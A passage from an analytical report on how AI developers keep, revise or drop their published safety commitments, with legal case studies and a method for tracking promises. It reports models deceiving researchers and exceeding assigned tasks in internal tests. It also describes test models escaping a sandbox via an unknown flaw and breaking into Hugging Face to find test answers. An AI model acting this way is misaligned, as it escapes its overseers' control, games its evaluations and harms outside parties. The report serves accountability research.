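The second dispute concerns Deep Think, a mode in which Gemini spends longer on hard problems. Under its *Frontier Safety Framework*, Google DeepMind assesses the risks of a new frontier model before its first external deployment. Gallagher quotes a further commitment to evaluate updates that bring "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". On 12 February 2026 Google released an updated Deep Think that scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning. Gemini 3 Pro, the model it was named after, had scored 31.1%. Part of that gap must come from the extra computing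 that Deep Think uses, but such a large jump seems to call for new tests.

When The Midas Project asked about Deep Think, a Google spokesperson replied that it ran on the older Gemini 3 Pro and that the existing evaluations, reported in Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025), applied. When asked again, Google said that it had also run further evaluations and that these confirmed the model was safe to launch.

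A week later the company released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own card. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Aces Benchmarks, I Suppose*, the new Deep Think was a way of running Gemini 3.1 Pro. If so, Google's first answer was wrong, and for seven days its customers used a model whose published safety evidence described a weaker one. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026) reports that the new model "significantly outperforms" the old one. The card also disclosed that Gemini 3.1 Pro had reached an alert threshold for cyber abilities (ConductAtlas, *Cyber Alert Threshold Disclosure*).

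Google may still have kept its promise. If it ran the further evaluations before the launch, as its second answer implies, it did what the passage Gallagher quotes requires and merely published late. Only Google knows when it ran them. The case against xAI is much stronger because xAI itself published the figure that proved it.

Google has since revised the framework. Google DeepMind's *Frontier safety* page lists four versions, the latest from April 2026. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an independent review, says the latest version is an improvement, partly because its security standard is stronger, but criticises its continued reliance on the company's own judgement. The latest version is the only one Google published without a press release.

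### OpenAI's clause about its rivals

Until OpenAI revised its safety framework in April 2025, it ruled out releasing any model whose risk remained above "medium" after safeguards. The revised *Preparedness Framework* lets the company release a model with "High" capability once it has sufficiently minimised the risks. It requires safeguards for a model with "Critical" capability while the model is still in development. An internal group recommends which safeguards to require, but OpenAI's leaders can reject its advice, and a board committee oversees their decisions.

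The most disputed sentence in OpenAI's updated safety framework lets the company "adjust" its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (Goldman and Kahn, 2025) reports reactions to the revision. Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute called it part of a race to the bottom, and the AI critic Gary Marcus took it as a sign that competition governs the company's decisions. Others praised the framework's clearer risk categories. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, was glad to see an update but objected that OpenAI no longer required tests of fine-tuned models, which have had extra training for a particular purpose.

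OpenAI addressed the worry when it announced the change, saying it would first confirm that the risks had really changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, and keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's. Outsiders can check whether it makes the public acknowledgement, but the other conditions depend on OpenAI's judgement.

A promise that depends on the least careful competitor becomes weaker as the number of competitors grows. If each rival had a 10% chance (an invented figure) of releasing a high-risk system without proper safeguards in a given year, the chance that at least one of four independent rivals would do so is 1 − 0.9⁴, or 34%. With ten rivals, it is 65%. OpenAI would often be free to use the clause, though it would not have to.

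OpenAI also narrowed its obligations by deciding which models counted. Goldman and Kahn reported that it released GPT-4.1 without a safety report the day before their article, on the grounds that it was not a frontier model. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology, an advocacy group, said companies had used technical definitions of "frontier" as an excuse not to publish evaluations. A later dispute, over GPT-5.3-Codex, was also about what OpenAI's wording covered.

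### Computing power for safety research

An older OpenAI promise concerned computing power rather than releases. In July 2023 the company created a team to work on controlling AI systems much smarter than people, and said that over four years it would dedicate 20% of the computing power it had secured by then to this work. It disbanded the team in May 2024. Kahn reported in Fortune that month, citing people familiar with the team's work, that the team had never received that share and that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down its requests for computing power. Jan Leike, who had led the team with Ilya Sutskever, wrote on leaving that the team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, agreed that the company had a lot more to do.

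The promise specified a number and a time period, but outsiders had no way to measure either. They learned about the shortfall only because people left the company and talked about it.

The promise should also have become easier to keep as OpenAI's computing supply grew. If the company had 100 units of computing in 2023 and tripled its supply every year, the 20 units it had promised would fall from 20% of the total in 2023 to less than 1% of the 2,700 units it would have in 2026. OpenAI apparently fell short in the first year, when computing was scarce and other teams wanted it for products. This fits the theory that firms break promises when keeping them is expensive, and it suggests that a long deadline does little to prevent early neglect.

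### Meta's promise to stop

Meta's February 2025 framework had the most direct wording of the four. If a model reached the "critical" risk threshold, Meta was to stop developing it. Meta could continue developing a model at the "high" threshold but was not to release it until safeguards had lowered the risk.

The definition of "critical" made Meta's promise narrower than it sounds. A model counted as critical only if it would "uniquely enable" someone to carry out a catastrophe and Meta could not mitigate the risk. If a rival already sold an equally dangerous model, Meta's model would arguably not meet the "uniquely enable" condition. Meta's definition therefore arguably contained the same exception for careless competitors that OpenAI stated openly.

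In 2026, the Future of Life Institute found that Meta had weakened or dropped its pledge to pause. Meta still rose from sixth place to fourth in the same edition of the institute's index, partly because xAI fell from fourth to seventh. No public evidence shows that Meta ever stopped a model under the original pledge, or that it had a model that should have triggered the pledge.

### Models and training that OpenAI held back

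In September 2026 OpenAI dropped GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to launch in October and expected to be much better at working without human help. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) summarises press reports that the model disregarded instructions, tried to deceive researchers and acted beyond its assigned tasks during internal tests. OpenAI confirmed that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*).

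This was easier for OpenAI than it would have been for a company with a single product. It had launched GPT-6 Astra earlier that month and two other GPT-6 models the week before, and it released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. Still, it gave up weeks of sales of a better model in a very competitive market, and no law required it to.

In August, OpenAI slowed work on Astra because of what it considered a critical cyber risk. It then paused reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards a model for successful behaviour, for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release. Its largest planned run of this training stayed on hold while smaller work continued. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* links the pause to an incident in late July, when two models being tested internally broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face.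 OpenAI stressed that it had not paused research or customer products.

| Decision | Connection with the published framework | What probably decided it |
|---|---|---|
| Slowing Astra, August | Close, because the framework requires safeguards during development at the Critical level | The framework, with the July incident adding urgency |
| Pausing training, August | No threshold named in the reports | The July incident |
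| Shelving GPT-6.1 Astra, September | Loose, because the main thresholds concern what a model can do, while the reported failures concern how it behaved | An internal standard |

These are inferences, because OpenAI has not published minutes of these decisions. The "bar" that GPT-6.1 Astra missed seems to have been a company standard for alignment, meaning how reliably a model does what its developers intend. OpenAI may well have raised that standard because of the July incident, since it began rewriting its safety rules afterwards. In *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, OpenAI said stricter requirements were slowing its releases.

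Outside pressure probably mattered too, but its effect is harder to isolate. In July more than 1,100 people working in AI asked the US government for a way to slow the race, and in early August the head of Hugging Face called for compulsory disclosure of such intrusions. OpenAI then asked California to extend its AI law to models still in training. Pranav Dixit of Business Insider, quoted by The Next Web, offered a cynical reading in which OpenAI advertises how powerful its unreleased models are and then takes credit for slowing them down. That motive could explain a two-week pause, but it is a less convincing explanation for shelving a finished model, because in doing so OpenAI also told customers that it had built something deceptive.

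An employee of Google DeepMind told Dixit that only the leading companies are in a position to ease off, and doubted that xAI would ever do so voluntarily. If that is right, OpenAI's restraint in 2026 is weak evidence of what a company would do when it was behind.

All three decisions are evidence that safety concerns can change what OpenAI does, but they are weaker evidence that its public promises do. Only the first closely matches the published framework, and a company with the same internal standards but without one might have made the other two.

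### Why breaches are easier to see than restraint

AI Lab Watch needed a published limit, a published test result and a product on sale to show that xAI had broken its rule. Outsiders may see nothing when a company keeps its promise by delaying a model, adding a safeguard or cancelling a training run. The model may never appear, or it may appear later with no mention of the earlier version that failed. The public learned of OpenAI's cancelled model partly because journalists found out about it.

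People also look harder for breaches than for delays. The Midas Project, for example, keeps a dashboard of policy changes and violations. Delays are harder to track because a company may not want to admit that a product failed its tests or reveal to competitors what it is working on.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that companies face 100 decisions in which a safety promise would be expensive to keep. They keep it 80 times and break it 20 times. If outsiders learn of half the broken promises and a tenth of the kept ones, they see 10 broken and 8 kept. Companies would appear from the public record to break their promises about 56% of the time, when the true figure is 20%.

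Known cases can also understate how often companies break their promises. A company can break a promise by using a dangerous model internally, or by never running the test that would have shown a problem, and outsiders may not find out. Restraint is sometimes very public, as OpenAI's pause was, because the company wants credit for it. A list of known cases therefore can't reliably show how often companies keep or break their promises.

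Vague wording also hides breaches. If the companies in the example had written promises so vague that outsiders could prove only one of the 20 breaches, the record would contain 1 breach and 8 cases of restraint. The apparent breach rate would fall from 56% to 11%, even though the companies had behaved the same way. xAI has one of the clearest breaches on record partly because it set a numerical limit and published its own failing result. Under the framework it adopted in June 2026, a model that lied on 71.9% of the questions would not clearly break any rule.

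## What legal liability for false statements changes

A company can get into legal trouble over a statement that no law required it to make. For example, it doesn't have to publish its password policy, but once it does, customers, investors and government buyers may be able to take legal action if it doesn't follow the policy. This legal risk raises *L* in the five-quantity model, the loss when somebody notices a broken promise.

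### Customers, investors and government buyers

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against a company whose statements are likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to them. It doesn't have to prove that the company meant to deceive. It usually can't fine a company for a first offence, so it seeks an order against further deception, then seeks a fine if the company breaks the order.

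After hackers took control of Twitter's systems in 2009, the FTC alleged that the company had misled users about how well it protected their information. Twitter accepted an order in 2011 and paid no penalty. From 2013 to 2019, it asked users for phone numbers and email addresses to secure their accounts, but also used them to target advertising. More than 140 million users provided them. In 2022, Twitter paid $150 million for violating the order.

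Securities law covers statements that mislead investors, even if the company wrote them for customers. In 2023 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) sued SolarWinds, which sells software for managing computer networks, and its security chief, Timothy Brown. The suit followed an attack, discovered in December 2020, in which Russian hackers hid malicious code in the company's software updates. SolarWinds had posted a "Security Statement" on its website telling customers that it required strong passwords and limited employees' access to its systems. The SEC alleged that staff knew of serious failures in both areas.

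In July 2024 Judge Paul Engelmayer dismissed most of the case but let the fraud claims over the Security Statement proceed, reasoning that investors could read the website too. He rejected the claims about blog posts, podcasts and press releases because their praise of the company's security was puffery, meaning it was too general for a reasonable investor to rely on. In November 2025 the SEC dropped what was left of the case and gave up the right to bring it again. No court decided whether the Security Statement was fraudulent, and SolarWinds paid the SEC no penalty.

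SolarWinds had to keep defending itself because it had described particular security practices. If it had written only that it took security very seriously, the claim would probably have failed along with the others. After the 2024 ruling, a cautious lawyer might advise a client either to improve its password practices or to stop describing them publicly.

The False Claims Act applies when a company knowingly or recklessly deceives the federal government to get paid. The government can recover three times its losses plus penalties, and an insider who brings the case gets a share. MORSECORP, a defence contractor in Massachusetts, reported a cybersecurity score of 104 out of 110 in January 2021. In July 2022 a consultant it had hired put the score at −142. MORSECORP did not correct its reported score until June 2023, three months after the government subpoenaed it. In 2025 it paid $4.6 million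 to settle, and the whistleblower received $851,000 of that.

The first score may have been an honest mistake, but that is a poor excuse for the eleven months after the consultant's result. The law's reward for whistleblowers also raises *p*, the chance that somebody notices, because it pays employees to compare a contractor's form with its network, which outsiders can't do.

### What Canadian companies deleted

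In June 2024 Canada amended its Competition Act to make companies prove their environmental claims. A company that made claims about its business as a whole, such as a plan to reach net zero, had to support them using an "internationally recognized methodology", a term the law did not define. The maximum penalty was C$10 million or three times the benefit from the claim, whichever was greater. If nobody could calculate the benefit, the penalty could reach 3% of worldwide revenue. From June 2025 private groups could also ask a tribunal for permission to bring cases.

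The Pathways Alliance, a group of six oil sands companies, removed nearly everything from its website and social media as the law came into force. It blamed uncertainty about what the law required. Canada's competition authority had been investigating the group's advertising since 2023, so the law may not have been the only reason.

In April 2025 Royal Bank of Canada dropped its target of C$500 billion in sustainable finance, saying its method might not have measured some of the activity properly. It also cited the law as a reason not to publish its ratio of clean energy financing to fossil fuel financing. The following month CPP Investments, which manages the national pension fund, dropped its 2050 net-zero commitment and also mentioned legal developments.

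Readers lost little when the bank withdrew a total it no longer trusted, but they lost more when it dropped the energy ratio, which would have helped investors check the bank's conduct.

The five-quantity model predicts that heavier penalties will silence firms that would have broken their promises. It leaves out honest firms that fear losing in court. Suppose announcing a true claim is worth 5 to a firm, and a mistaken ruling that the claim is unproven would cost it 20. The firm will stay silent if it thinks the chance of such a ruling is above 25% (5/20). If the penalty rises to 100, a chance above 5% is enough. Vague rules and large penalties together can therefore deter true claims as well as false ones.

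In its November 2025 budget, the Canadian government said its greenwashing rules had led some companies to slow or reverse their environmental efforts. It moved to end the right of private groups to bring greenwashing cases and to drop the rules' reference to an internationally recognised methodology. Companies would still need adequate evidence for their claims.

Firms had begun to keep quiet about climate targets before Canada changed its law. South Pole, a consultancy that sells climate services, surveyed more than 1,200 companies in 2022. About a quarter had set science-based targets but did not plan to publicise them. These companies may still cut their emissions, but outsiders can't hold them to targets they never announced. It is not known whether the Canadian companies that deleted their claims also changed their conduct.

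### How California made safety frameworks binding

California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act, usually called SB 53, took effect in January 2026. Its main duties apply to AI developers with annual revenue above $500 million, which must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, meaning incidents that cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in property damage. They must then follow the framework and not mislead anyone about their compliance (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*). Before releasing a powerful new model, they must also publish a summary of their risk assessment and of the steps they took under the framework, according to Anthropic, which endorsed the bill.

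The law leaves most of the framework's content to the company. "It's totally up to them to choose what the rules are," Tyler Johnston, the founder of The Midas Project, told Fortune (reported in Forlini 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*). A company can also rewrite its framework, but it must publish the new text and its reasons within 30 days.

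California's penalty is at most $1 million per violation. Even the smallest company covered has revenue of $500 million a year, or about $1.4 million a day, so the maximum fine for a violation is less than a day's revenue. Canada's penalty of 3% of revenue would cost the same company $15 million. Gallagher doubts that California's fine deters a company like OpenAI, which investors had valued at $730 billion. But the fine is only part of *L*. A lawsuit can also force a company to hand over internal documents, and a finding that it broke a safety law might worry its customers.

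Other governments have built on the same idea. *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, 2026) and *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (the law firm Morrison Foerster, 2026) describe the two newest state laws.

| Law or code | What it requires of large developers | When |
|---|---|---|
| New York's RAISE Act | Publish a safety framework and report critical incidents within 72 hours | From January 2027 |
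| Illinois SB 315 | Similar duties, plus a yearly independent audit | From January 2027, with audits from 2028 |
| EU code of practice | Signatories write a framework, follow it and give it to the EU's AI Office | Fines possible from August 2026 |

Companies can choose whether to sign the EU code, but the law behind it, the AI Act, binds them either way and carries fines of up to 3% of worldwide revenue. Illinois is the first American state to require an outside check of whether a company followed its framework.

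### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model, in February 2026. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said it was the first model to reach the "High" category for cybersecurity under the company's Preparedness Framework. The framework required models with high cyber risk to have special safeguards against behaviour such as deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding their abilities. The Midas Project alleged that OpenAI broke SB 53 by releasing the model without these safeguards.

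OpenAI's safety report was inconsistent. According to Gallagher, the company said in the introduction that it was activating the safeguards for the category, but acknowledged on page 29 that the measures might not appear to meet the framework's standard.

OpenAI replied that the framework's wording was "ambiguous". It said it had meant to require the safeguards only when high cyber risk occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. It had explained this in the safety report released with the model. OpenAI believed that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked this autonomy, so it concluded that the safeguards were unnecessary.

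Even on OpenAI's reading, the defence depends on the model's long-range autonomy, which the company had said it had no definitive way to assess. It told Nolan that it had relied on indirect tests and the judgement of its internal experts. The Midas Project pointed out that an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model had already topped global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. It also argued that if the rule was unclear, OpenAI should have clarified it before the release.

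Several people did not find the framework ambiguous, including Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode; the writer Zvi Mowshowitz; and Steven Adler, who used to work on safety at OpenAI. All three often criticise AI companies, but their reading does seem more natural, because a company that wants two conditions to apply together can easily write "and".

In a consumer deception case, the FTC would ask how a reasonable reader understood the promise, so a company would gain little by explaining afterwards what it had meant. SB 53 excuses a false statement that a company made reasonably and in good faith, but it has no such exception for failing to follow a framework. A court would therefore have to decide what OpenAI's framework required.

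No court has done so. The attorney general's office, which enforces the law, told Nolan it could not confirm or deny any investigation. Ten months later, California had announced no penalty over the model.

In September 2026 The Midas Project made another allegation, about OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a second document that OpenAI had published in May to meet its legal duties. The framework covers four kinds of risk, and defines tiers from one to three for most of them: cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. But Forlini reports that OpenAI assigned no tiers in the safety reports for GPT-5.6 or GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI had assessed these models under the Preparedness Framework, which The Midas Project says has no assessment of loss of control.

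OpenAI again said it was confident that it had complied. It has some room to argue this, since it promised to estimate risks using tiers only "where appropriate and practicable", called most of the loss-of-control tiers "exploratory", and set none for manipulation. The complaint about loss of control looks stronger than the complaint about missing numbers, because SB 53 itself requires a summary of the company's catastrophic risk assessments, whatever format the company uses.

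### The intrusion that the law did not cover

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. To measure their full ability, it had switched off the filters that normally stop them from carrying out cyberattacks. It ran them in a sandbox, a closed environment whose only link to the outside was an internal service that fetched software packages.

KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that the models then found a previously unknown flaw in that service and moved from machine to machine until they reached one with internet access. They reasoned that Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data, might be storing the answers to their test, and broke into its systems using stolen credentials and other methods. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion days before OpenAI traced it to its own test.

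SB 53 did not require OpenAI to report any of this. According to KQED, companies must report only incidents that kill or injure someone or cause catastrophic harm, and the law expressly excludes safety evaluations like this one. Companies have 15 days to report an incident that qualifies, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. They report to a state emergency office, not to the public.

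OpenAI's legal framework has a similar gap. It applies to models the company has released, but only "in some cases" to models it uses internally. The public learned of the breach because Hugging Face announced it on 16 July and OpenAI then identified its models as the cause. OpenAI and Anthropic were the only leading developers that had disclosed escapes of this kind. The others may have had none, or may not have disclosed them.

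That August, OpenAI asked California for a stricter law that would require monitoring for such incidents during training and testing, even though it had lobbied against SB 53 a year earlier. It had warned then that small companies could not easily absorb the cost of regulation. Darren Kimura, who runs a company that sells AI control systems, raised a similar concern about OpenAI's new proposal. He said in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) that it could protect established companies from smaller rivals, but that the rules might also be necessary.

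California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened an investigation in September and served a subpoena at the end of the month, according to his office's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). He sued on 16 November. The first page of his office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, both much older than SB 53.

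California's complaint against OpenAI relies heavily on the company's voluntary statements. It alleges that OpenAI repeatedly assured the public that it tested models in secure environments and monitored them closely, while missing or ignoring signs that its agents had escaped. It also alleges that OpenAI broke its internal policies. OpenAI had admitted to Attorney General Bonta's office that it lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, but the state says the company refused to give details of all the incidents. A company spokesperson said the suit appeared to single out OpenAI for a problem that every major AI lab had identified (Barmann, 2026, *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance'*).

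If the state wins, it will have used OpenAI's own assurances to penalise conduct that the new law did not require the company to report. The older law can also bring larger penalties, because a court can count each person misled as a separate violation, at $2,500 each. If a million people were misled, the maximum would be $2.5 billion, although a court would be unlikely to go that far.

A company that had never described its sandbox would be harder to accuse of deception, though it could still face the nuisance claim. OpenAI's rivals therefore have reason both to test more carefully and to publish less about how they test.

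Florida has used the same approach. In June 2026 it sued OpenAI and Altman under its deceptive practices law and other laws, seeking up to $10,000 per violation, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026). The Florida Attorney General's Office alleges that OpenAI falsely assured users that ChatGPT was safe. Neither state's case has produced a judgment.

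Bonta had also negotiated directly with OpenAI over its plan to restructure. In October 2025, after a long investigation, he announced concessions that included a commitment that "safety will be prioritized" (California Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan*, 2025). An agreement with a regulator has more force than a blog post, but a promise to prioritise safety is hard to enforce without specific duties.

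### Whether enforceable promises become thinner

Anthropic endorsed SB 53 partly because the bill would formalise what it and other developers were already doing, and cited its Responsible Scaling Policy as an example. But it published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework on 19 December 2025 rather than make that policy its legal framework. According to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025), this made Anthropic the first major AI company to explain how it would comply. The framework covers cyberattacks, weapons, sabotage by AI and loss of control, and sorts models into risk tiers.

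Gallagher objects that Anthropic's legal compliance framework attaches no binding safeguards to these tiers. The voluntary policy still contained a commitment to pause at the time, so Anthropic could break that policy's more demanding promises without violating the framework. Gallagher adds that an outside audit would not help much, because Anthropic would probably pass if the document was designed to be easy to comply with.

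OpenAI's two documents fit this account. The company describes its Frontier Governance Framework as meeting "baseline legal requirements" and uses its Preparedness Framework for practices that go further. It published the Frontier Governance Framework three months after the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, which had shown how a watchdog could use detailed wording against the company.

Other evidence suggests that the law is not the main cause of weaker promises. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its general commitment to pause from its voluntary policy, where SB 53 created much less legal risk. Other companies had weakened their frameworks before the law took effect. xAI kept its numerical limits in the framework it wrote for California and removed them only six months later. Competition and the rising cost of safeguards can explain all of these changes without any threat of a fine.

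Legal duties have also broadened some disclosures. OpenAI's legal framework covers loss of control and harmful manipulation, and its four risk categories match those in a model framework that METR based on the EU code. The code therefore probably led OpenAI to address risks that its voluntary framework had left out, though in very cautious language. The legal framework also rules out deploying a model whose remaining risk is above an acceptable level, but OpenAI decides what level is acceptable.

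A law could set minimum standards so that companies could not choose such easy ones. Gallagher compares this with American accounting, where an independent board writes the rules and the SEC oversees the board. Dean Ball, a policy analyst, has argued that AI is changing too fast for lawmakers to define the best standards, and that SB 53's flexibility is a strength. Canada's experience somewhat supports his worry, because companies there withdrew claims partly over an undefined standard.

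So far, the clearest effect of SB 53 on published safety policies is that Anthropic and OpenAI each have two sets of promises, one that the law makes them follow and a stricter one that is voluntary. Readers may wrongly assume that the stricter set is the legally required one. But the voluntary set still carries legal risk, because SB 53 also bans materially false statements about how a company manages catastrophic risk, wherever the company makes them. Anthropic can change its Responsible Scaling Policy or fall short of it without necessarily breaking the law, but it can't knowingly tell the public that it is following the policy when it isn't.

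## How to record whether an AI safety commitment was kept, revised or dropped

Lists of known breaches are biased, so a better record starts with the promises themselves and follows each one until the company keeps, breaks, changes or drops it. Anyone with time and a spreadsheet could do this in five steps:

1. Save every version of the document with its date, including footnotes and appendices.
2. Split the text into single claims. For each claim, note who will act, what they will do, what triggers it and by when.
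3. Before looking for evidence, write down what would count as a breach.
4. Give each claim one status, judged against the text in force when the trigger occurred.
5. Ask the company about any apparent breach and record its reply.

### Saving and splitting the text

The first step matters because companies' own lists of changes can be incomplete. OpenAI listed twelve changes when it revised its Preparedness Framework in April 2025. *Silent Revision* (2026), a study of changes to AI safety frameworks, found that the list included the new clause about rivals but not a new footnote. Under the footnote, a model that OpenAI makes by fine-tuning, compressing or distilling a model below the High threshold will ordinarily need no further safeguards. (Distilling means training one model to imitate another.)

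Anthropic keeps an unusually good archive, but in May 2026 it offered marked-up comparisons for only four versions of its policy, and these did not include version 3.0, the complete rewrite. Software can do some of the work of tracking changes. Open Terms Archive's *GenAI EU* collection has checked the published terms of generative AI services twice a day since November 2025, and the same method would suit safety frameworks.

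A promise that Anthropic made when it launched Claude Opus 4.5 shows how to split a text:

- **Actor:** Anthropic
- **Act:** write a report on the risk of sabotage by the model
- **Trigger:** a new frontier model "clearly exceeding" Opus 4.5's capabilities
- **Deadline:** none

Splitting the promise into parts shows that Anthropic committed to writing the reports but not to publishing them, and that it did not specify how much better than Opus 4.5 a model had to be to require one. A coder could therefore decide in advance to record a breach if Anthropic releases a model that beats Opus 4.5 on a named index and, 30 days later, can't or won't confirm that a report exists. Treating silence as a breach is harsh, but Anthropic would know whether it had written the report.

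When Wang and colleagues scored companies on the White House commitments, they took each indicator word for word from the commitments, but refined the criteria for meeting it as they scored and found disagreements. That is understandable in a first attempt, but someone who already knows what a company did may unintentionally write a criterion to fit it.

### Seven statuses

| Status | When to use it |
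|---|---|
| Kept | The trigger or deadline arrived and the company did what it promised |
| Kept late | The company did it after the deadline |
| Not yet triggered | The condition or date has not arrived |
| Breached | The trigger arrived, and the evidence chosen in advance shows that the company did not act |
| Revised before the trigger | The company changed the promise first and announced the change |
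| Removed without notice | The promise disappeared or lost its force, and the company did not announce it |
| Impossible to check | The wording is too vague, or outsiders can't get the evidence |

If a company rewrites a promise after it has come due, instead of keeping it, the original version still counts as broken. A promise that covers every new model needs a separate entry for each one, since a company might keep it for one model and break it for the next.

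The next table applies the statuses to six real promises. They were chosen to illustrate different outcomes, so the mix does not show how often companies keep their promises.

| Promise | Status | Evidence | Company's reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: write a sabotage report for models clearly beyond Opus 4.5 | Kept, for Opus 4.6 | Anthropic published the report in February 2026 | Not needed |
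| Anthropic: pause if safeguards are not ready | Revised before the trigger | Version 3.0 dropped the general commitment | It published its reasons at length |
| xAI: release no model that lies on half or more of the MASK questions | Breached | xAI's own model card gives 71.9% for Grok Code Fast 1 | The limit did not apply to a coding model |
| xAI: have outside experts test its safeguards | Removed without notice | The promise is in the February 2025 draft but not in the August text | None found |
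| OpenAI: add misalignment safeguards to models with High cyber capability | Breached, on the plain reading | OpenAI's safety report for GPT-5.3-Codex | The wording was ambiguous, and the rule also required long-range autonomy |
| Google: evaluate updates that bring a material increase in performance | Impossible to check | Google published no new tests with the February 2026 Deep Think update | It had run further tests, which confirmed the model was safe |

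Some of these statuses are debatable. xAI's February document was a draft, so a strict reviewer might decide its promises never took effect. Anthropic's status depends on the company's own judgement that it had not yet reached the thresholds that would have required a pause.

The OpenAI line is the hardest to code. OpenAI wrote in the introduction to its *GPT-5.3-Codex* safety report that it lacked "definitive evidence" that the model had reached the High threshold but was treating it as High anyway. On the plain reading, this means the commitment was triggered. But on OpenAI's reading, the status would be "impossible to check", because the company could not definitively measure long-range autonomy. A record should show both readings and explain why the coder chose one.

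### Keeping the text and weakening the text

A tracker needs separate scores for compliance (whether a company does what the current text of its commitment requires) and strength (how much that text requires). This is because a company can improve its compliance by promising less.

Suppose a company makes ten firm promises that fall due every year. In the first year it keeps eight and breaks two, so its compliance is 80%. It then deletes the two it broke and changes three others from "we will" to "we may". The next year it behaves as before, but its compliance rises to 100% because it keeps the five firm promises that remain and the "may" statements can't be breached.

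A reviewer can measure strength by giving each "will" two points, each "may" one point and each missing promise none. The company's text started with 20 points and now has 5 × 2 + 3 × 1 = 13, a fall of 35%. The points are arbitrary, but any scale that ranks "will" above "may" and "may" above nothing would show a fall.

Google DeepMind's framework changed in this way between versions 2.0 and 3.0, as Stelling and colleagues documented:

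| Subject | Version 2.0 | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| The written case that a model is safe | "will be updated" | "may be updated if deemed necessary" |
| Threshold for AI that speeds up AI research | Gives doubling the 2020–2024 rate as an example | Refers only to "historical rates" |
| Who oversees decisions | Names three councils | "appropriate governance function" |

Google did not break a promise by publishing the new text, but the new promises will be easier to keep. A fair measure also has to count improvements. The Future of Life Institute credits Google with adding material on manipulation, misalignment and its internal use of models.

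*Silent Revision* records separately whether a change weakened a promise and whether the company announced it. Anthropic's removal of its pause commitment counts as an announced weakening, and OpenAI's footnote as a silent one. An announcement makes a change easier to judge, but it doesn't restore the protection the old promise offered.

### Why removed promises stay in the count

Suppose another company has made 20 promises, four of which have not yet been triggered. Of the other 16, it has kept nine, breached one and removed six.

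- Leaving out the removed promises: 9 ÷ 10 = 90% kept
- Counting them: 9 ÷ 16 = 56% kept

If the score left out dropped commitments, a company could raise it by deleting any promise it expected to break. For corporate climate targets that ended in 2020, leaving out the 320 that disappeared would raise the success rate from 61% to 88%.

The lower figure does not mean that the company broke the other 44% of its promises, because it may have replaced some of the six it removed with stricter ones. A tracker should link each old promise to its replacement so that nobody counts both. It is safest to publish both percentages.

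The number of promises that nobody can check should appear beside the numbers kept, revised and dropped. Otherwise, a company that kept three easy, precise promises and made forty vague ones could score 100% and look better than a company that made twenty demanding promises and broke one.

### Looking for additionality

A company may keep a promise without changing what it does. The simplest test is to look at what the company did before it promised. Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI already had safety frameworks when they agreed in Seoul to publish them, so a "kept" entry for that commitment is weak evidence that the promise had any effect.

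Signatories can also be compared with companies that never signed the Seoul commitments. By METR's count, 12 of the 20 eventual signatories had published a framework, while Alibaba and DeepSeek, which did not sign, had published none. Differences between countries could explain this gap just as well as signing, because Alibaba and DeepSeek are both Chinese and METR also found no framework from the three Chinese signatories (01.AI, MiniMax and Zhipu AI).

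The most persuasive sign that a commitment changed a company's behaviour is an expensive step that the company takes only once the commitment's trigger is met, especially if rivals without the commitment don't take it. OpenAI provided some evidence of this when it activated cyber safeguards for GPT-5.3-Codex without being sure that the model had reached the threshold. Anthropic's use of classifiers against biological weapons is similar evidence, though both companies also had other reasons to act.

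Wang and colleagues suggest that companies publish a report six months after making a commitment, explaining what they did and whether they would have done it anyway. This would be another self-attestation, but if a company named the practices it had changed, outsiders could compare the report with its older documents.

### The existing trackers

The Midas Project graded the 16 original signatories in its Seoul Commitment Tracker after the February 2025 deadline. It gave no company more than a B−, gave six an F, and found that ten had not publicly fulfilled every part of the commitment. METR, by contrast, lists frameworks from ten of the same 16 companies. METR counts documents, while The Midas Project also judged whether each one contained everything the company had promised. Meta and xAI therefore appear on METR's list but count as failures on the tracker.

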